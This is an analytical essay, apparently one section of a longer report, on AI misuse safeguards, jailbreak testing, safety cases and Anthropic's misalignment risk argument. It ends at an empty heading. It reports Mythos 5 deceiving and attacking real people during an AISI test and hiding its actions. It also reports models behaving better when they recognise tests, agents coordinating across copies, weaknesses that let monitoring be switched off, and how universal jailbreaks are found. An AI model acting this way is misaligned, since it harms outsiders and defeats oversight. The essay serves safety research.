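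### When precaution should end

A rule requiring a developer to strengthen safeguards unless it can rule out danger can easily make them permanent. Testers can never prove that no user, with any tools, could get dangerous help from a model, and the next model usually arrives before they have settled the question for the last one. The rule can also become arbitrary if the developer has not said in advance what evidence would resolve its doubt, because it can then keep or drop a restriction on the same evidence.

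The history of ASL-3 partly supports this objection. In May 2025, Anthropic called the protections on Opus 4 provisional and said it might remove them if further study showed the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong for every model above the threshold.

The best reply is that the models changed. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 has the ability it could not rule out in Opus 4. A company that had removed its filters in February 2026 because of the laboratory trial would therefore have needed them again within months. This answers the objection that the precautions are permanent better than the objection that they are arbitrary, because no comparable public laboratory trial supports the newer judgement, and the last trial found that AI helped novices less than experts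 had expected.

Developers can also loosen a precaution without lifting it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. That suggests the original filters were far broader than necessary. Still, a filter that is too broad at launch is easier to correct than one that is too weak, because nobody can take back what a model has already told an attacker. Some researchers still think the restrictions hold back useful work. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* warns that applying guardrails like those on Fable 5 at launch to every new model could slow the discovery of treatments. In November, Turner (2026) wrote in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* that anyone doing real biology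 with the newest version would probably run into a guardrail.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* observes that developers now make many decisions in the grey area below a threshold. It proposes extra levels based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. These levels would make the decisions less arbitrary by tying each protection to a particular finding. If a later test showed that the model did not remove an obstacle, the developer would know which protection to drop.

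A developer could go further and state a numerical rule for lifting its protections, but the rule would need careful wording. Suppose Anthropic had promised in 2025 to lift its protections if a laboratory trial's upper estimate of the increase in novices' success was below 2.8 times, the level it considered acceptable in its own analysis. The 2026 trial would have met that condition, with an upper estimate of 2.62. Yet lifting the protections would have been unwise, because the participants had little training in using AI and newer models were already available. A better rule would require participants who are practised at using AI, the most capable model then on sale, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling. Such a trial may never take place, so the developer should also set an expiry date for each precaution. To renew a precaution, it should have to publish its reasons and an estimate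 of how many legitimate requests the precaution has blocked.

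## Protections against misuse and how far they can be relied on

When a developer strengthens a model's safeguards because tests showed a dangerous capability or could not rule one out, the model is only as safe as those safeguards. Developers rely on defence in depth, with several layers of protection between a dangerous capability and a malicious user. Outsiders know much more about the reliability of some layers than of others.

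### What each layer does

Access control determines who may use a model and under which restrictions. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described vetting users as a way to compensate for loosening other safeguards, such as for people who test the model's safety. Vetted users therefore usually face fewer safeguards than the public, so a mistake in vetting matters more.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but anyone who can retrain the model can undo it.

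Filters, also called classifiers, are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic designed its output filter to keep scoring the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, any request that set off the filters went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice.

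Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company builds a safety margin into its filters by blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and clearly harmful ones score above 70. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the filter will still stop an attacker who disguises a clearly harmful request and takes 20 points off its score. A wider margin also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier launch.

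Monitoring conversations afterwards can be slower and more thorough than filtering, because no user is waiting. A small, cheap model can scan every conversation and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Monitoring can also find patterns across many conversations, which is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic from Fable and Mythos for 30 days. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help. Monitoring works better against a campaign that lasts for weeks than against a single dangerous answer, which the attacker has already received.

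Rapid response means that a developer that discovers a jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, can retrain the filters, close accounts or, in the worst case, withdraw the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

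All the other protections depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because a thief can run a stolen model without filters or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, noted that a thief would need little besides the weights. It estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Because the files are large, a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Copying a two-terabyte model takes 23 days at one megabyte a second, but less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second.

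### How much several layers add

Suppose a model has four layers of protection and each misses 1 harmful attempt in 10. If they fail independently, 0.1⁴ of attempts, or 1 in 10,000, get past all four. If they all miss the same attempts, three layers add nothing and 1 attempt in 10 gets through. Real layers probably fall in between. If each later layer missed half of what got past the earlier ones, 0.1 × 0.5³ of attempts, or 1 in 80, would get through.

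Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a safeguard is not very reassuring when someone can keep trying. Over 10,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and a simple program can make that many tries.

| How the four layers fail | Attempts that get through | Tries needed for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10,000 | About 6,900 |
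| Each later layer misses half of what reaches it | 1 in 80 | About 55 |
| All together | 1 in 10 | 7 |

Layers of protection made from AI models are unlikely to fail independently. Anthropic's 2024 plans used Claude models to monitor other Claude models, and a dangerous request that one of them fails to recognise may well get past the others too. Rapid response to a jailbreak can begin only after monitoring or an outside report reveals it. Theft of the model's weights bypasses every layer on the company's own service.

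*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report from the research group FAR.AI, compares good safeguards to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison holds as long as the layers of safeguards don't share a weakness, the way two engines would if they drew on the same contaminated fuel.

Developers could measure how often their layers of protection miss the same requests. Testers would send 1,000 harmful requests with only the first layer switched on, then send the same requests with only the second. If each layer misses 100 and they fail independently, about 10 requests will get past both. If 60 get past both, the second layer stops only 40 per cent of the requests that get past the first, although it stops 90 per cent of requests when tested alone.

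Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and notes that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends that developers report on each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

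### Attackers who learn

The 63 per cent figure assumes that each try is independent. That assumption fits lorries crossing a bridge better than attackers, who can learn from the attempts that came closest to succeeding. Suppose this learning doubles their chance of success per try after every 1,000 failures, starting from 1 in 10,000. They then have an even chance of succeeding within about 3,000 tries, compared with 6,900 without learning. After 5,000 tries, their chance of having succeeded is about 95 per cent rather than 39 per cent.

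A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so someone who finds one may go from succeeding once in 10,000 tries to succeeding nearly every time, and can share the technique with other people. A single failure rate can't describe that change, so it is more useful to know how much effort a jailbreak takes to find and how long it works before the developer fixes it.

The developer can also respond during an attack, whereas nobody can reinforce a bridge during a storm. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1 in 100 chance that the company closes the attacker's account. An attacker whose attempts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success then has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account. With 100 accounts, that chance rises to about 63 per cent, so the developer also has to make new accounts hard to get. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely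 prevent universal jailbreaks. With Fable 5, it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before attackers use them at scale.

### What tests have found

The most extensive public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the effort required had risen sharply. An expert using a publicly known weakness broke one system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, while breaking those of another system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new technique.

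Other protections were weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's red team, which Davies leads, had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. The tests are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that protections against hacking had reached the level of those for biology a year or so earlier.

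More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into its defences. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

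*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported a FAR.AI test of how much it costs to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into components, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Finding one that worked in every domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

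These figures probably overstate how well the models are protected, because they apply to an attacker who puts in little effort. Experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI therefore treats its standard as a minimum. A model that fails it is badly protected, but one that passes may still be insecure.

Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5 need the same caution. Before launch, an external bug bounty on its cybersecurity filters produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, that result is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with one every 330 hours or so. Ten equally skilled people working full-time would put in 330 hours in less than a week. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief testing period before the launch.

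Automated testing has since become faster than human testing. By October 2026, when it completed its red-teaming goal, Anthropic had compared an automated system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of filters, for 24 combinations. The system matched the best human submission in one combination and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

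The 24 combinations share questions and filters, so they are not independent tests. Anthropic's announcement gives no success rates, though the company plans to publish a fuller account. Still, the result should let Anthropic find and fix weaknesses much sooner. It also suggests that attackers who built a similar system could find weaknesses in two days that used to take skilled people weeks to find, unless the company noticed the attackers and closed their accounts first.

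### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, although it disagreed with the government about the danger. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

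Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had reached only into the filters' safety margin. Several less capable models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

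This argument resembles the claim that the eroded *Challenger* O-rings had a safety factor of three. It is better in one respect, because Anthropic expected some jailbreaks and built the margin to absorb them, while the O-rings' designers expected no erosion. But the filters still let through something they should have blocked, and this technique's limited success is weak evidence about how well the next one will work.

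The episode also showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. A technique that reveals information already available from a free model would rank low even if it worked every time.

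### How the standard rises with the attacker

Safeguards that stop a lone amateur may do little against a government. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry defend against stronger attackers as their models become more capable.

| What the model can do | Whom the protections should stop | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
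| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Roughly RAND level 4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research | Any users, including those backed by leading states, and the company's own staff | Roughly RAND level 4, adjusted to the strongest plausible attacker |

The policy's example of a well-resourced group is a programme with millions of dollars and help from people who recently earned doctorates at top universities. Such a group could easily afford the $14,000 in FAR.AI's test, so the result provides little evidence about the second row of the table, even though it is fairly reassuring for the first.

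RAND's security levels run from 1 to 5. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading states' hackers. Level 5 is for those states' top-priority operations, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes these attackers as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

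Level 4 looks too low for the last row of the table, because a leading state might make it a top priority to steal a model that greatly accelerates AI research. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk guessed that most leading laboratories were only between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4.

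Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, so its own recommendations now call for security of this kind. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments to measure how much they would slow its staff, but had put off most of the matching physical security. It had also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. Its broader goal is to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, almost eight months after the announcement. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

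### Limited and staged release

A developer that doubts its safeguards can add a safety margin by giving fewer people access to the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave access only to a small group of organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software. Two months later it released the next version as Fable 5, which had filters and was available to the public, and Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners.

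Anthropic still limits the latest version of Mythos to vetted network defenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its cyber-capable models. This caution was reasonable, because Mythos took 31 minutes in a test to write working attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

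In the earlier invented example, 100 groups a year attempted an attack, and the safeguards could let through 1 attempt in 1,000. If vetting kept out 99 of those groups, the other safeguards could let through 1 attempt in 10 without increasing the risk. But vetting would have to be very good to keep out that many, and a criminal who steals a vetted user's password gets past it.

Limited release also gives defenders time. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period from when defenders know about a capability to when malicious users can get it cheaply. During that time, companies that maintain software can use the model to find and repair flaws. But the buffer is shrinking. The institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.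 If the gap stayed the same, the head start that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have run out between August and November. A developer can lengthen its own delay by pausing general releases, as Anthropic did that November, but this does not stop other developers' models from catching up.

### What the protections cost legitimate users

At launch, Fable 5's filters diverted slightly less than 5 per cent of sessions to the older model, or almost 50,000 in every million. If 10 in every million were serious attempts to cause harm and the filters caught all 10, more than 99.9 per cent of the diverted sessions would still be innocent. That share of false alarms is tolerable when the user still gets an answer from a good model, but it would be much harder to justify if the filters refused to answer.

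The safeguards burden some users more than others. Someone who asks for help with a novel may never notice the filters, but biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for most professional questions until Anthropic loosened the biology filters in August. The filter that Anthropic added after the suspension flags more of programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests. Business customers also had to accept 30-day storage of their data. Mythos 5 was available to only a few biologists at first, and Anthropic gave no clear date for wider access.

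Hidden restrictions are worse, because users can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's limits or a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

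GovAI's proposed standard would have developers publish both their false-alarm rates and their success at blocking attacks. Publishing both makes sense because a filter could catch every dangerous biology question by blocking all biology questions, including harmless ones. The standard also recommends vetted access for researchers, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes its safeguards.

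### Why open weights remove most of the layers

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these protections, because the model then runs on computers the developer does not control. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal training, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

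That ratio probably understates the difference in risk. A closed model's developer can notice a jailbreak and fix it, so the attacker may have to start again, whereas a successful attack on an open-weight model keeps working for as long as anyone has a copy of that model.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during training is one protection that can still work after the model is published. The institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while it keeps useful ones. It is not yet clear how precise this method is. Much of the biology that would help someone make a weapon also helps people make vaccines, and a capable model may be able to work out some of what its developer left out.

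## Evidence that a model will not cause harm on its own

Protections against misuse do little to stop a misaligned model. Filters screen for dangerous requests, but a model can also do harm while carrying out an innocent one. A developer that follows the 2023 rule assumes that a highly dangerous model is misaligned until strong evidence shows otherwise, so it must produce that evidence before deploying the model.

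### Safety cases

The developer has to show that the model cannot cause the harm, that it has no tendency to, or that something would stop it. Suppose a model writes code for an AI laboratory and might plant a flaw that lets it copy itself to outside computers. The developer could show that the model is not good enough at hacking to do this, that it has no tendency to try, or that code reviewers and network controls would catch the attempt.

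A model that counts as highly dangerous can cause extreme harm, so its developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of it. The developer may still be able to argue that the model could not cause the harm without somebody noticing in time.

Engineers use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to argue that a system is safe. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it will not sabotage the company's research. Narrower claims support the main one, and tests, records or analysis support each of those. A reader can then see which conclusions fail if a piece of evidence is wrong.

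A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that has spent heavily on a model has a similar reason to look only for evidence that the model is safe.

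### What testing can establish

The obvious evidence about a model's disposition is a large number of tests in which it does nothing harmful. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true chance of a failure in each test is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for a small *p* gives

95 per cent upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

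| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A bound of 1 in a million would be excellent for most products. For a model that people use a billion times, it still allows 1,000 failures, and one could be enough to cause extreme harm. Testing agents is also expensive, because they may work for hours on a task. If each run costs $10 in computing, 3 million runs cost $30 million. If the developer finds a failure and retrains the model to remove it, the count strictly has to start again, because the retrained model is a different model.

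Engineers have already reached this limit with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered programs that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams each write a version of the program and the system uses the majority output. The calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, which engineers cannot establish without an impractical amount of testing.

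Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who wants much more confidence than that needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. Developers of large AI models have little evidence of this kind because they cannot yet explain in enough detail how the models work.

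Testers can learn more from each test by measuring how likely the model was to behave harmfully, even when it didn't. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester sends it once. But the largest elicitation probability in a sample of queries rises predictably as the sample grows, so the researchers could use a small sample to forecast the largest probability in a much larger one. Hydrologists use a similar method to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

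The forecasts predicted behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions across up to a thousandfold increase in queries, for example from a trial with 10,000 queries to a service that handles 10 million. This improves on counting failures, but testers still have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for and use queries that resemble the ones the model will receive in use.

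### Models that recognise tests

Both methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, but a model can often tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed cases of them sabotaging safety research. However, both models that AISI checked for the ability to distinguish tests from real use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, could do so. Without prompting, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it may have suspected this just as often.

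Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of them. If it passes 3 million tests, only 30,000 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real. The upper bound on its failure rate in use is then 1 in 10,000, not 1 in a million. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no upper bound. The developer usually doesn't know the percentage, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

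A model can pass a test for cheating because it has learned to please whoever is grading it. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that shows this. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means, including cheating. When they gave it programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, it cheated more than it had before this training. When they presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that it was expected not to cheat. The version without the extra training cheated about as much either way. The researchers created this model deliberately, so the experiment does not show that Anthropic's ordinary models do the same.

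A model can also do harm because it wrongly believes it is in a test. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026, evaluators told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 said it believed it was in a simulation but continued its attack when the evidence made this less plausible. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in use than in tests, because some may behave better.

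### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The August Risk Report contains one of the most detailed public arguments that particular models will not cause a catastrophe on their own. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. Anthropic counts a model's reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

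Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- working below its ability on safety research in general
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- leaving hidden flaws in code for later models to use
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running inside the company without authorisation
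- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

It divides the risk by whether the misalignment is known or unknown. It then divides unknown misalignment into pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

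risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic grades these terms in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would someone prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

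Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately and unnoticed. In tests, the models were poor at complicated reasoning they did not write down, at leaving their intentions out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing the right moments to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But the evidence comes mainly from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in those tests. According to him, Anthropic also disclosed that it had put a good deal of grading pressure on the models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to write what graders like.

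Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that months of monitoring would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the misalignment if the model cannot hide it, but only a 20 per cent chance if it can. If monitoring reveals nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.6 per cent for a model that cannot hide it, but only to about 8 per cent for one that can. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model can hide its misalignment, the figure is about 1.4 per cent, more than double what it would be if Claim 1 were certain.

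Claim 2 is that known misalignment will cause little catastrophic harm. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, mostly because they were trying too hard to complete a task, and has found no sign of a hidden aim behind this. The grade for this claim covers only catastrophic harm, so a model can waste a lot of its users' time by regularly cheating on programming tasks without affecting the grade.

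Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It considers such misalignment unlikely based on either its experience with earlier models or its alignment tests alone. Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its study of how it trained the current models each support only "somewhat unlikely". The four together are stronger evidence than any one alone if they are independent, but all of them rely partly on the company's ability to notice misalignment.

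Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz objects that it matters much more for a dangerous model, which has a strong reason to behave better when it recognises a test. An average across ordinary models therefore understates the problem, because a harmless model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test. He also worries that Anthropic, knowing what its tests measure, may unintentionally train models towards good results. Claude raised the same concern in its own review of the argument, which Anthropic included in the Risk Report.

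Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4, which concerns context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz points out that a model could be misaligned only when it is sure it is not in a test, or when it has enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving. Few tests could reproduce either condition. The claim therefore rests mostly on experience with earlier models and on how hard it would be for a current model to carry out a catastrophic plan from beginning to end.

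The next two claims are about stopping a misaligned model. Claim 5 is that a model would need many attempts to cause most kinds of catastrophe, many of those attempts would be visible to monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then intervene. One automated monitor covers all the work that most staff do with Claude through the most common agent tools, but only 5 per cent of certain other work. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, though in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Researchers then read roughly 50 cases a week.

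If a monitor sees 5 per cent of a model's actions and recognises half of the harmful ones it sees, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of catching any one harmful action. Over 100 independent attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. As with misuse, monitoring protects well against a long campaign but hardly at all against a single act. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report was also less reassuring about one-off harmful actions than about extended schemes. A model trying to copy itself out of the company might need to succeed only once, and Mowshowitz is not persuaded that Anthropic could reliably prevent this or limit the damage afterwards.

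He also doubts that the company would always notice. Before a review prompted by OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, Anthropic had failed to spot 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, including three in which models broke into real systems. A METR employee who attacked the monitoring system found several new weaknesses, but the ones Anthropic already knew about were more severe. The known weaknesses include simple ways to turn the monitoring off, although the models did not mention these when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses.

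Claim 6 is that the company would be somewhat likely to prevent pervasive misalignment from causing a catastrophe, even if it did not know the model was misaligned. This is hard to accept, because monitoring would already have missed misalignment that affected much of the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz rejects the claim for this reason.

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the risk. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but insufficient, because much of the harm from OpenAI's incident was incidental and did not require deliberate sabotage by a model. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, partly because it would be hard to engineer undetected.

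In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". An overall rating of "very low" is hard to reconcile with Claim 8, which rates one part of the risk as only low, because the total cannot be lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would have rated the overall risk "medium".

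Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities, change suddenly with scale or be more aware of tests. It also acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Admitting these limitations is sensible, but any one of them could make several claims wrong at once.

Outside review of the argument was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the argument can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot check the data behind it. METR had far more access when it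 reviewed the section on automated research.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Ten days after the date that the Risk Report covers, Mythos 5 began to attack real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. The testers had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Mythos 5 went beyond the test and acted against outsiders in nine of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one.

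In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them or their AI coding tools run harmful code.

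The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but concluded that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that the outcome had depended on human vigilance. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

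AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task legitimately, and nobody had told it to avoid real people. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real.

Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The true rate under these conditions would probably be between 10 and 36 per cent if the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Failures can therefore spread from one copy of a model to another, and the 3/*n* rule does not allow for this. The five other models did nothing similar in their 44 runs, but even under the 3/*n* rule, that result excludes only failure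 rates above about 7 per cent.

Anthropic's first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused on how to evaluate capable agents safely. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) went further, attributing this incident and the company's own to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

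In AISI's own follow-up that month, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor explanation for the whole incident. The results also show that developers can learn little about how a model will behave by asking it what is right. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

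The two organisations broadly agree about what happened, and their accounts fit part of the Risk Report's argument. Mythos 5 was pursuing the task it had been set, and its attempts to hide its actions were clumsy. But the model that Anthropic thought unlikely to have strong covert capabilities was willing to deceive people and conceal what it had done. The attack also falls outside all eight pathways, since the target was neither an AI developer nor a government. Anthropic could fairly reply that the attack was nowhere near a catastrophe. The incident is weaker evidence about how well Anthropic's own monitoring works, because AISI ran the test and had no monitoring designed to watch it live.

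### How much margin the argument provides

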